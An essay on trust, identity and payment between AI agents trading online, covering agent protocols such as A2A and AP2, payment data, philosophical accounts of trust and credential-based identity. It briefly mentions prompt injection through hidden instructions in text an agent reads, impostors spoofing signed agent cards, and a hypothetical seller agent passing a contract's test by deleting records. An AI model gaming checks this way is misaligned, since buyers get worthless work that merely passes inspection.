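# Trust and trustworthiness as design requirements for autonomous AI agents on the internet

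## How AI agents deal with strangers online

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling a tool, sending a message or making a payment. Most agents on the internet now run on large language models. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it. The principal and operator are often the same, but not always. For example, a small shop may be the principal of a purchasing agent that a software company operates, and the company can replace the model without the shop noticing. The agent on the other side of a deal is the counterparty, which has its own principal and operator.

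Payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, a payment standard that Google and several partners introduced in 2025. When an agent makes the purchase instead, it becomes unclear whether the user authorised that particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user meant or a model's mistake, and who is responsible for a bad transaction. Some of the usual safeguards also stop working. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that confirmation steps, holds and review queues all assume a human decision, which an agent's payment doesn't include.

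The counterparty may also be a stranger. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the example of a tenant's agent that has to deal with agents from vendors it has never encountered, running models whose origins it cannot inspect.

Researchers were discussing this problem well before language models. Stephen Marsh proposed one of the first computational models of trust in 1994, and by 2002 Huhns and Buell had written about trust among agents on the web in *Trusted Autonomy*. They argued that autonomous systems would meet situations nobody had anticipated, so nobody could test them fully and people would ultimately have to trust them. They wanted "a principled basis for that trust" and suggested that reputation networks could supply part of it.

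### One purchase, from discovery to payment

Suppose a company authorizes its buyer agent to spend $200 on having duplicates and misspelt addresses cleaned out of a customer database. The agent finds a seller agent that offers the service but requires the full $200 in advance. The two have never dealt with each other.

A buyer agent that needs a file cleaned and a seller agent that offers this service would probably find each other through A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for the messages agents use to hand work to one another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how it works. The seller publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on its website that lists its agent's skills and how to reach it. The buyer agent reads the card and sends a message describing the job. The seller agent opens a task, which moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and returns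 the cleaned file as the task's output. The buyer agent does not see the seller agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

The seller writes its own card, and Ghumare remarks that the examples of skills in it are "closer to product copy than to documentation". The seller's software also sets the task's state, so "completed" is only the seller's report that it has finished, and the delivered file may still contain half the duplicates.

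To do the cleaning, the seller agent may call a database program or an address-lookup service through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for agents to use tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). These calls happen on the seller's side, where the buyer can't see them.

Payment involves two more standards. One of them, AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), is for proving that a user authorised an agent to make a purchase. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a "Human Not Present" mode, in which the user signs constraints beforehand, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use. Later the agent chooses a specific purchase and signs for it with its own key. The seller and the payment companies each check, for their own part, that the purchase fits the constraints. In the data-cleaning case, the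 company might approve up to $200 for this one job, with the permission expiring the same evening.

x402 is a standard for making a payment as part of an ordinary web request. It takes its name from the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Coinbase's *How it works*, the client asks for something and the server replies with a price, a payee and the forms of payment it accepts. The client signs a payment and repeats the request with the proof attached. A service called a facilitator verifies the payment. It also records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee, usually moving a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. Coinbase started x402 and has since handed it to a foundation with 40 members, and the standard now has support for cards too, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July. AP2 and x402 can work together, AP2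 for the authority and x402 for the transfer.

By this point the company has paid the $200, and no step has checked the database. AP2 protects the company from overspending by its own agent, and the seller from buyers who lack authority. Its signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves others to resolve it. *A402* (2026) treats x402's looser link between payment and service as a defect, and proposes a payment system that binds the transfer to the execution of the service. That would help against a seller that takes the money and does nothing, but not obviously against one that runs its cleaning program and returns bad data.

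The underlying payment software sometimes fails. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed problem reports from software projects in this area and found nine about payment settlement. In one project, a paid service ran even though the payment had never gone through, and in another, the server rejected a valid payment.

### How much agents really pay each other

The $200 job is far larger than the typical payment today. In the 30 days up to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402. They totaled $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each on average.

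Payment totals are a poor measure of trade between independent agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. About 21% were fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. The value of independent trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and the blockchain data cannot narrow that range.

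Hodge examined how much of the money came from agents rather than scheduled scripts, which leave the same trace. Of the $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, about $25.6 million remained after screening out self-payment and similar patterns. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The lower figure may be too low, because the test counts an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script. The estimate also leaves out card purchases, which don't appear on a blockchain. Still, the public evidence suggests that agents' payments to strangers are so far small in total and typically worth cents each.

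### Who is it, how has it behaved, is the work right?

The buyer agent's doubts about the seller all concern identity, reputation or validation. Identity lets others recognise an agent again and link its actions to someone responsible. Reputation is a shared record of the agent's past conduct, or a score computed from that record. Validation is an independent check of the work, or of the software that did it. Hu and Rong (2025) compare the main designs for trust between agents in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* and conclude that no single mechanism is enough. One of those designs, the Ethereum proposal ERC-8004, keeps separate registers for identity, reputation and validation.

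Knowing who runs an agent doesn't establish that it will do good work. A credential may prove that a certain registered company runs an agent selling data-cleaning services, but the company may be bad at cleaning data. Many agents also have a name but no history. Jin and colleagues found 238,206 ERC-8004 identities on one blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, and only 11,705 pieces of feedback, so at least 95% of the agents registered there have no feedback.

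A long history can also mislead. If the buyer agent treated past payments as a sign of satisfied customers, a seller could fool it by paying itself a few thousand times. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments in their data would cost about $355,583 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay. Even an honest record covers only earlier jobs. Hu and Rong note that someone can manipulate a language-model agent in the middle of a task, for example by hiding instructions in the text it reads, and that a good reputation doesn't prevent this. In the example, the customer database itself could contain such text.

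Validation comes closest to checking what the company cares about, but it too is incomplete. Even if the file is perfect, the company can't tell from it whether the seller kept a copy of the customer list. If the file is bad, validation shows only that, and the company still needs to know whom to pursue to get its $200 back.

Some work is also hard to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts tasks such as mathematical proofs, which a machine can verify, with open-ended research, which takes people a lot of effort to check. Data cleaning falls in between. A short program can count the postcodes that do not exist, but perhaps only the company can find out whether two entries for "J. Smith" are the same customer.

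### What each side has to get right

A buyer agent needs good judgement about how far to trust a seller. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust placed in another party to what that party can really do. An agent that trusts too readily pays for bad work, while one that is too suspicious turns away sellers who would have done the job well. A buyer agent therefore has to treat the agent card as a claim, look for evidence that the seller could not have written itself, and know how much its principal can afford to lose. Language models tend to be overconfident, which is one reason to run some of these checks outside the model. AP2 treats an agent in a transaction as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, with no language model involved, to do the verifying.

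The seller agent must deserve to be relied on, which requires at least that it be competent at the work and willing to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness also requires a certain motive. Permission to act is a much weaker condition. In 2002, Huhns and Buell distinguished security, which authenticates a party and authorises its actions, from trust, which concerns whether the party will choose, among the actions open to it, the ones that serve your interests. Ghoroghi makes a similar point about buildings, where cyber-security covers whether an agent is compromised but not whether an uncompromised agent is any good.

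A seller benefits little from being reliable unless it can show that it is. To do so, it needs a lasting identity, a truthful card, and work that others can check. A new seller may do excellent work but have no evidence of it yet, so a buyer agent that declines its offer has not made a mistake. Buyers lose money when they trust a poor seller with impressive evidence.

A buyer who pays in advance takes on almost all the risk, but if payment comes on delivery, the seller risks doing the work for nothing. A company also has to trust its own agent, which may misread its instructions or pursue a badly specified goal. Economists call this general difficulty the principal–agent problem, and Tomašev and colleagues expect it to become harder to manage once agents act for many different people and for one another.

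### When to accept the $200 job

Clean data would be worth $260 to the company. If the seller does good work, the company gains $60 after paying the price. If the work is bad, the file is useless and the company loses the $200. Write G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the probability that the work will be good. Over many such jobs, the average result per job is

pG − (1 − p)L

and the buyer agent should accept when this is above zero. Rearranging gives

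p > L / (G + L) = 200 / 260 ≈ 0.77.

Hiring a seller that does good work seven times in ten loses $18 per job on average. At eight in ten the average is a gain of $8, and at nine in ten a gain of $34. Breaking even requires a high success rate because a bad job loses more than three times as much as a good job gains.

The rule assumes that the work is either good or worthless, that the company cares only about the average, and that the alternative is to do nothing. The last assumption is often false. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also do a task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or go to a partner it already trusts. If one of these would bring in $20 on average, the stranger has to beat $20 instead of zero, and the threshold rises to 220/260, about 0.85.

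The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a 5.5-cent purchase with the same proportions still requires 0.77 confidence in the seller. But the buyer agent can sensibly spend much less on estimating p. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a floor below which an agent skips negotiation, contracts and verification, because they would cost more than the task is worth. Most of the payments that Jin and colleagues counted are probably below any such floor. For a $200 purchase, the agent can afford to spend something on estimating p, and it could lose a good deal by getting it wrong.

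## What philosophers mean by trust, and what this asks of a design

The rule for accepting the $200 job uses one probability and two sums of money. A farmer could use the same rule to decide whether to plant before a possible frost. Most philosophers would say that the farmer isn't trusting the weather, and many would say that the buyer agent isn't trusting the seller either. Both are relying on something, which means acting on the assumption that it will happen, whatever would cause it.

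Reliance doesn't require certainty. Someone who relies on an event only has to "plan on it happening", as the philosopher Richard Holton puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*). An agent can therefore rely on a seller while expecting one job in five to fail.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), began with the fact that people can't guard everything they care about. She could not always watch her stamp collection or take her rubber tree travelling, so other people had to look after them, presumably people she trusted. Her best-known point is that relying on someone counts as trust only if that person could betray you. A friend who sells the stamps betrays her, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner.

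We can also merely rely on the same person. In *The Problem of Trust*, Faulkner (2017) repeats an example about Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could rely on his daily walk as they relied on a clock. Kant did not walk for their sake, so he would not have let them down if he had stayed in bed one morning, even if that had made them late.

The distinction matters for a buyer agent's design even if the agent has no feelings. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker separates predictive expectations, about what someone will do, from normative ones, about what they should do. If the cleaned database comes back full of duplicates, a buyer that had only made a prediction can lower its estimate of the seller and move on, but a buyer with a normative expectation also has a complaint and needs someone to take it to.

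### Four accounts of trust

The main accounts of trust divide over whether it matters why a competent party is willing to do the task.

On the **risk-assessment** view, which Diego Gambetta's work represents, people trust when they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low enough, whatever that person's motive. This view fits the rule for the $200 job. Its critics object that it equates trust with reliance. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust...*, describes Jack, who has done a task every time Jill asked. If Jill knows nothing else about him, Buechner argues, she should not trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he happened to feel like it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, likewise argue that a number alone is not enough and that the person trusting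 also needs a theory of the other party's mind.

A defender of Gambetta can answer that a good estimate would take Jack's reasons into account. That seems right, but then a design needs a way to assess reasons as well as results. Two sellers might each do good work eight times in ten, but one fails on foreign addresses and the other does careless work whenever it expects nobody to look. Their scores would be identical, but a buyer could safely use the first for domestic files and would have to inspect everything from the second.

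Russell Hardin calls his account of trust **encapsulated interest**. On this account, I trust you because I think it is in your interest to attend to mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. This is attractive for commerce because it gives a buyer reason to expect good work from a seller who has no affection for them.

It has trouble with single encounters, as Faulkner shows with the Trust Game. An investor has £100 and may give some or all of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies this amount, say by four, and the stranger decides how much to return. If the investor gives everything and the stranger splits the £400, each ends up with £200. A stranger who expects many more rounds has a reason to share, but one who will play only once can keep all the money. Yet people largely cooperate in single games, which the value of a continuing relationship can't explain.

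Hardin has a partial answer. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, list three ways he thinks one person can take on another's interests: an ongoing relationship, love or friendship, and the wish to keep a good reputation. A seller that will never meet this buyer again may still want the next buyer's business. But reputation only works this way if other buyers hear how the first sale went and can recognise the seller.

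Another objection is that wanting a relationship to continue doesn't make someone trustworthy, even when the relationship is long. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an employer who treats women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His interest in the relationship makes him reliable in some respects, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Similarly, a data-cleaning seller could clean every file perfectly to win repeat business while selling copies of the customer list, as long as its customers never found out.

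Baier's own account deals with such cases by requiring **goodwill**. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, she describes trust as including a usually implicit belief in the other's goodwill and competence. Karen Jones's early account, from 1996, adds the expectation that the trusted person will be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them.

Goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers for directions without assuming the strangers feel friendly toward them, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones later gave up the goodwill account of trust because she could not find a workable meaning for "goodwill". If it means personal liking, it excludes most strangers, and if it covers any positive motive, it becomes a "meaningless catchall".

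Katherine Hawley's **commitment** account of trust leaves out motives. It holds that you trust people to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and leaves the rest for you. You may rely on the leftovers, but you have no grounds for complaint if they stop. If the two of you had planned to eat together and you had said that you were looking forward to it, you might reasonably expect an apology.

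Andrew Kirton gives the counterexample of an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor was struggling in the water while the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats, and he trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. If Kirton is right, people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. This seems more damaging to Hawley's account as a definition than as a guide to commerce, where buyers mostly want sellers to do what they agreed to do. A worse problem for commerce is that knowing about a commitment may not help a buyer much in predicting what the seller will do. Hawley counts implicit and unwelcome commitments too, and a seller can make an explicit promise without intending to keep it.

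### Trusting the trustworthy

Degli-Esposti and Arroyo report Onora O'Neill's view that what matters is that people can trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. She thinks "increasing trust", which designers often speak of, is the wrong aim.

The figures from the data-cleaning job show why. Good work gains the company $60 and bad work loses it $200. Suppose 60 sellers do good work and 40 do bad work. A buyer agent that hires 50 of the good sellers and 5 of the bad ones earns $3,000 and loses $1,000, for a net gain of $2,000. A more trusting agent hires all 60 good sellers and 10 bad ones, for a net gain of only $1,600. An agent that trusts everyone hires all 100 sellers and has a net loss of $4,400.

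Bad sellers also adapt, because once buyers reward the signs of trustworthiness, sellers who lack it gain from copying those signs. Faulkner compares them to viceroy butterflies, which blue jays would eat but leave alone because viceroys look like monarchs, which make a poor meal. How far the copying spreads depends on the population, so a designer can't assume that most sellers who look honest are honest.

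### Can one agent trust another?

Risk assessment is easy to carry over to software, because an agent can estimate a probability and act on it. Faulkner elsewhere uses the term "predictive trust" for relying on another party in this way while believing that they will come through. He distinguishes it from "affective trust", which includes the expectation that the other party ought to come through. Only affective trust can be betrayed.

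Encapsulated interest applies less directly to agents. It requires the seller to have something to gain from future dealings. The party with something to gain is usually the operator, who receives the money, and a developer can program the agent to protect that income. But if the operator plans to shut the business down next week, the agent's polite behavior is not evidence that the operator has an interest in future dealings.

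When Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", she seems to have used "artificial" for bodies such as firms and governments, to which she was willing to ascribe a will, rather than for software. Buechner argues that software cannot be the kind of agent that is trusted, because it has no first-person point of view and so cannot know what it is for it to be responsible for a task or to have a normative expectation. That argument depends on a disputed view of minds. A more practical difficulty is that the seller's agent works for the seller, so even if a language model could have goodwill, the buyer would have no particular reason to expect any.

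Hawley's account fits software agents better because it doesn't depend on why a party keeps a commitment. An agent can send a signed promise to deliver a file with no more than ten duplicates, and the buyer's agent can check whether it did. It is less clear whose promise this is. If the agent alone made it, the buyer has nobody to hold responsible if it is broken. If the agent made it for a company, the buyer is trusting the company through its agent, which is a familiar arrangement.

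*Keep Trusting* argues that trust between people and trust in AI systems share a conceptual core but are distinct. On this view, a designer can ask what trust in AI systems needs without first settling whether software could betray anyone.

### Taddeo's "e-trust"

Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, developed an account of trust for agents without mental states or feelings. She calls trust in digital settings "e-trust" and models it between software agents that choose rationally.

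Suppose a buyer agent is comparing sellers. It scores each one by dividing the number of successful actions towards a similar goal by the total number of attempts, so a seller that has cleaned 45 files properly out of 50 scores 0.9. Only a seller that scores above a threshold counts as trustworthy. The designer may fix the threshold, or the agents may calculate it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo puts it above both that average and the level the buyer could reach by doing the job itself.

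The score applies only to that kind of goal, since an agent may be good at collecting data about someone's purchases but bad at keeping the data private. The buyer doesn't need to have met the seller, because any agent can consult the record. But a seller with no record gets no e-trust. The buyer and seller can still do business, and Taddeo compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who dealt with each other before they had grounds for trust.

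Once the buyer agent has chosen a seller in this way, it saves effort twice. It doesn't have to clean the file, and it doesn't have to supervise the seller. For Taddeo, e-trust is this saving of effort. It is a "second-order property", meaning a property of the relation between the agents rather than another relation alongside it. She writes

T(P(A, B, g))

where P is A's purchase of a good g from B, and T is the trust that makes the purchase easier. If trust were simply a relation between A and B, she argues, then trusting a seller on eBay would mean trusting the same person as a lawyer or an astronaut. Many philosophers avoid this problem more simply, by treating trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do some particular thing.

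Taddeo also proposes a measure. If x is the level of resources that the buyer spends, from 0 to 1, the level of e-trust is

y = (1 − 2x)³

With no supervision, y is 1. It drops to about 0.51 at x = 0.1, to zero at x = 0.5, and to −1, which is complete distrust, at x = 1. The cube represents the influence of context, and a designer can substitute another odd power. Taddeo doesn't fit the curve to any data.

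Low supervision is evidence of trust only when the agent has enough at stake to make checking worthwhile, so the measure works poorly for small payments. An agent that spends 5.5 cents on an address lookup and checks nothing would score close to 1, whether it has excellent grounds for trusting the seller or just doesn't mind losing the money.

Taddeo also describes high trustworthiness as a guarantee of future good behaviour, which is too strong. Buechner's example of Jack applies here, and an operator can also replace the model that earned an agent's record. Taddeo assumes her agents are rational, and anyone analysing them knows exactly which criteria they use to decide. Nobody currently has that knowledge of an agent built on a large language model.

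### Trust in the system and the people behind it

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani gave a different account in 2011. According to *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), they began with a demanding model, in which one party normatively expects another to do something and the other is responsible for doing it. This model fits software badly because it is hard to say how a program could be responsible, so they turned to Walker's idea of "default trust", the habitual confidence people have in the good order of a familiar place.

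Default trust can also be "diffuse". Airline passengers expect proper service from the airline as an organisation, rather than trusting one particular employee to print the ticket and another to count the seats. If their seat has been sold twice, they resent the airline. Buechner and Tavani extend this to networks that include software agents. A company could then trust a marketplace for data services without having an opinion about any single seller in it.

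This would help new sellers, who start with no reputation in Taddeo's system but could rely on the marketplace's. But such trust is only sensible where the marketplace works well, and the evidence so far is discouraging, since about a fifth of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced were fictitious. An open protocol also has nobody to handle complaints. The passenger with no seat knows which company to blame, but a buyer who found a seller through A2A and paid it through x402 has used several systems whose makers never promised good work.

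Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, argues that people can trust autonomous agents and that trust requires some unpredictability. If an agent's behaviour were fully predictable, relying on it would be enough. Durante illustrates three ways of securing a result with the example of a music producer who has hired a band. A contract gives the producer compensation if the band fails to play its concerts. Making the band mime to a recording prevents a bad performance. But if the producer wants to show that the band is great live, neither is enough, and everyone has to trust the musicians to play well.

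The $200 purchase involves all three. A refund would be compensation, and a spending limit is prevention. Deciding whether two entries for "J. Smith" are the same customer takes judgement, which the buyer has to leave partly to the seller. Durante also answers the objection that software can't feel remorse or fear punishment. A third party can publish an agent's failures, which serves some of the purposes of a public apology. A worse record can also make the agent less likely to be chosen, though whether that is a sanction depends on who bears the loss.

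Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf are less relaxed about unpredictability. In a passage that Durante quotes, they say they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and point out that software can change itself several times during one slow conversation with a person. Their main concern is with the people responsible for agents, and in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011) they argue that those who design, implement and deploy agents are crucial to any discussion of e-trust. They are probably right about commerce. A buyer has little to gain from a data cleaner that behaves unpredictably, and any unpredictability that remains is a good reason to want a human who will answer for it.

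### From accounts to requirements

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of trust, but a designer doesn't need to choose one. Each theory identifies something a buyer would want to know or have before handing over $200.

| Account | What the design should supply | What the buyer in the example still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Evidence that the seller is competent at this kind of task | A record, if the seller is new, and a full check of the work |
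| Encapsulated interest | Something the seller gains from future dealings | Assurance that the seller can't return under a new name |
| Commitment | A stated promise that the buyer can hold against someone | A promise about the quality of the file |
| Default trust, and the developer's part | A human or organisation that answers for failures | Anyone obliged to put the failure right |
| Goodwill | Care for interests the buyer can't watch over | Any evidence of it |

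The first three requirements are mostly engineering problems, and partial solutions exist. A designer's job is to change the situation in which trust is needed, so David Gauthier's objection to adding sanctions or future rounds to the Trust Game does not apply to design. Gauthier, whose view Faulkner discusses, objects that these additions change the situation instead of explaining why trust was rational in the original one.

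Goodwill is different because no current mechanism can show that a seller cares about the buyer's interests. Reputation and deposits can penalize a seller for harming the buyer when somebody notices the harm. They protect much less against harms like the copied customer list, unless someone discovers the copying.

No technical mechanism fully ensures that a human can be held responsible for what an agent does, either. A credential can name the company behind an agent, but it doesn't make the company accept liability, and AP2 doesn't settle disputes. The buyer still depends on contracts, card companies and courts, and suing to recover $200 will often cost more than that.

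### Monitoring and "trustless" design

If requirements are missing, a buyer can watch the seller more closely or leave it less room to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the more you monitor and constrain people, the less you trust them, and that beyond some point this replaces trust. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car has stopped trusting the friend. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. Faulkner goes further and describes trusting as taking no precautions, as when a car owner accepts a mechanic's quote without asking for a second one.

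But some precautions seem compatible with trust. Parents who let a teenager drive to a summer job can buy extra insurance without showing distrust, as the Internet Encyclopedia points out. The insurance limits the parents' possible loss without restricting the teenager's choices. A spending limit on a buyer agent also caps the loss, but it removes some of the agent's options.

Monitoring people can also make them behave worse, or at least remove a reason to behave well. Philip Pettit argues that people want the good opinion of those who trust them, so showing trust can encourage reliability. There is no obvious reason to expect a data-cleaning program to behave better when trusted or worse when tested. When one software agent checks another, the main drawbacks are the money and time spent and sometimes a loss of privacy, so an agent should generally check whenever the loss it is likely to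 prevent outweighs these drawbacks.

Some designers want to remove the need for trust altogether. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin presented a system for payments "without relying on trust", and a school of computer security called "zero trust" has the motto "never trust, always verify". Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or take it to court. In Xu's design, the buyer agent deposits its payment in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The seller agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed the task, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. This requires no trust between the agents, "only trust in the contract's code and the blockchain's execution environment".

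This proposal is strong for tasks that a machine can verify completely. If the buyer wants a mathematical proof, the seller's character and motives hardly matter once the proof has passed a reliable checker. The proposal also suits strangers who will meet only once, which is where Hardin's account is weakest.

Critics reply that such systems move trust somewhere else. Kearns describes Bitcoin as replacing trust in a central bank with trust in mathematical proof and computer networks, and in Xu's own description the parties still have to trust the contract's code. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo compare the difference between dependability and trustworthiness to the difference between applying a policy and writing one. A dependable machine applies the policy correctly, but whoever wrote the policy may have done so carelessly or in one side's favour. They add that unexpected risks call for competent,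 honest and benevolent people, because nobody can write a rule for a situation nobody foresaw.

The data-cleaning job shows how much discretion a contract can leave the seller agent. Suppose the contract pays out when the file contains no invalid postcodes. The seller could correct the invalid postcodes or delete every customer record that has one, and either file would pass. The company can add a rule against deletions, but then the seller could replace each invalid postcode with a valid one from the wrong town. Each new rule removes some of the seller's discretion but takes work to write and test. At some point, it takes less work to find a seller that aims to get the addresses right than to add more rules.

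Helen Nissenbaum, whom Durante quotes, favours "pockets of high security" for the transactions that need them, but not as the norm everywhere. That phrase seems to describe what smart contracts can do for agents better than "trustless" does. A contract can hold the $200 until the file passes its tests, and return the money if it fails, but it can't retrieve a stolen customer list. For that, the company would need to know who was running the seller agent.

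## Establishing who an agent is and whom it acts for

Suppose the stolen customer list turns up for sale, and the company wants to find whoever ran the seller agent. It has the agent's web address, some signed messages and a payment receipt, and possibly none of them leads to anyone it could take to court. An identity check can establish four separate things:

- that whoever sent a message controls a particular cryptographic key or web domain
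- which person or organisation operates the agent and answers for it
- that the principal authorised this particular act
- which configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory) is running now

A digital signature is a simple way to identify an agent. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can then check that a message was signed with the private key and hasn't been altered since. A web domain can also identify an agent, because only someone who controls tidyrows.example, for instance, can publish files there. But a thief can sign messages with a stolen key, and anyone can rent a domain for a few dollars.

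In the $200 job, the company mostly wants to know who the operator is, so that it has someone to pursue, while the seller mostly wants proof that the company authorised the purchase, since otherwise the company might dispute the charge. Both would like to know the configuration, which is the hardest item on the list to establish because an operator can change it without changing the key.

The usual web tools only partly establish who an agent is and whom it acts for. OAuth, the common standard for letting one application use an account on another, identifies an application that its developer registered in advance. Sharif (2026) objects in *Agent Identity Framework* that this "authenticates the container" and not the agent making decisions inside it. If a software company runs buyer agents for a thousand shops through one registered application, the logs show only the application, and revoking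 its access stops all thousand agents. An operator could register each agent separately, which weakens the objection, but many will not bother. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check. Sharif works for a security company and is proposing a remedy, so an independent count would be useful.

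### What a signed agent card proves

A2A agent cards are the simplest form of identity, because the seller writes its own. The provider's name and signature are both optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. A card can therefore be complete without showing who runs the agent.

If the card has a signature, the buyer's software checks it in three steps. It first rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that cards with the same content always produce identical data. It then fetches the public key. The signature identifies the key and, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the web address of the key set that contains it. Finally, the software checks the signature against the rewritten card. This check fails if even one character has changed.

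The weakness is in the second step, because whoever signs the card also chooses the address. An impostor could register tidy-rows.example, copy the real seller's card, change the payment details, sign the result with a new key and publish that key. The signature would be valid. To catch this, a buyer needs its own rules about whose keys to accept, where to get them and what to do when someone revokes one. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, makes the same point and notes that under the standard, cards only "may" have signatures and clients only "should" verify any they find. An attacker who can alter a signed card could avoid verification by deleting the signature, unless the buyer refuses unsigned cards.

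Two buyers can also receive different cards from one seller, each with a valid signature. AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual for an agent-building software library, describes a function that rewrites the card for each request and signs the new version. This has innocent uses, such as showing extra skills to existing customers, but a buyer shouldn't assume that others have seen the same claims and had a chance to challenge them.

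A signed card is still worth keeping because the company can later show that a promise in it, such as deleting customer data within a day, came from the holder of the signing key. To connect that key to a person or organization, the company needs evidence from outside the seller.

### Credentials from a third party

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has two standards for evidence of who an agent is and whom it acts for. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create, usually without a central registrar. It points to a short document listing the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a statement about the holder, signed by an issuer. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* lists version 2.0 of the credential standard as one reason identity checks on agents have become practical.

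For the data-cleaning job, an auditor might confirm that TidyRows Ltd is a registered company and that it runs the agent with a certain DID. The auditor signs a credential containing the DID, the company's name and an expiry date. When the buyer agent asks who it is dealing with, the seller agent sends this credential. It also signs a random number that the buyer has just chosen, which proves that it holds the key for that DID and hasn't copied somebody else's credential. The buyer's software checks both signatures, the expiry date and the auditor's list of revoked credentials.

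The buyer could not have learned much from the DID alone, or from an entry in a public register such as ERC-8004's, because one person can create a thousand of either. The link to an operator comes from the issuer, so it is only as reliable as the issuer's checks.

Hu and Rong find credentials most useful at first contact, when a buyer has no other evidence. Credentials also suit language models, which can invent a qualification but can't produce an issuer's signature. But an issuer may be careless, or come under the control of those it is supposed to check. Website certificates have already had this problem. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and made false certificates for Google and others. Browsers accepted these certificates until browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers.

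Hu and Rong also warn that people may assume a credential covers more than the issuer checked, for example by reading the auditor's statement as approval of how TidyRows handles customer data.

Revocation is slow because it takes effect only when verifiers learn of it. Suppose a thief steals the seller's key at nine in the morning, the auditor revokes the credential at ten, and buyers download the revocation list once a day. The thief can pose as TidyRows until the following morning. A credential that expires after an hour would remove most of this delay, but the seller would then need a new one 24 times a day and couldn't trade when the auditor's server was down. Sharif proposes an "agent passport" that anyone can verify offline with the issuer's public key. This makes checking quick and private, but a verifier that stays offline can't find out whether the issuer has since revoked the passport.

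### An AP2 mandate for the $200 job

The seller needs to know whether the buyer agent may spend the company's money. AP2 provides for this with two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample similar to the data-cleaning job, with a $200 cap, one approved merchant, a one-hour expiry and a $199 purchase of trainers.

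With the employee away from the screen when the purchase happens, the $200 job would go like this:

1. The buyer agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one item, the cleaning service in TidyRows' catalogue, and names TidyRows as the only seller. The payment mandate allows at most 20,000 cents, payable only to TidyRows. It also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the checkout mandate, so that nobody can use it for a different purchase. Both contain the buyer agent's public key and expire that evening.
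2. An employee reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the employee's key.
3. The buyer agent agrees the details with TidyRows, which signs a checkout for one cleaning job at $200.
4. The buyer agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for exactly that checkout, and signs them with its own key.
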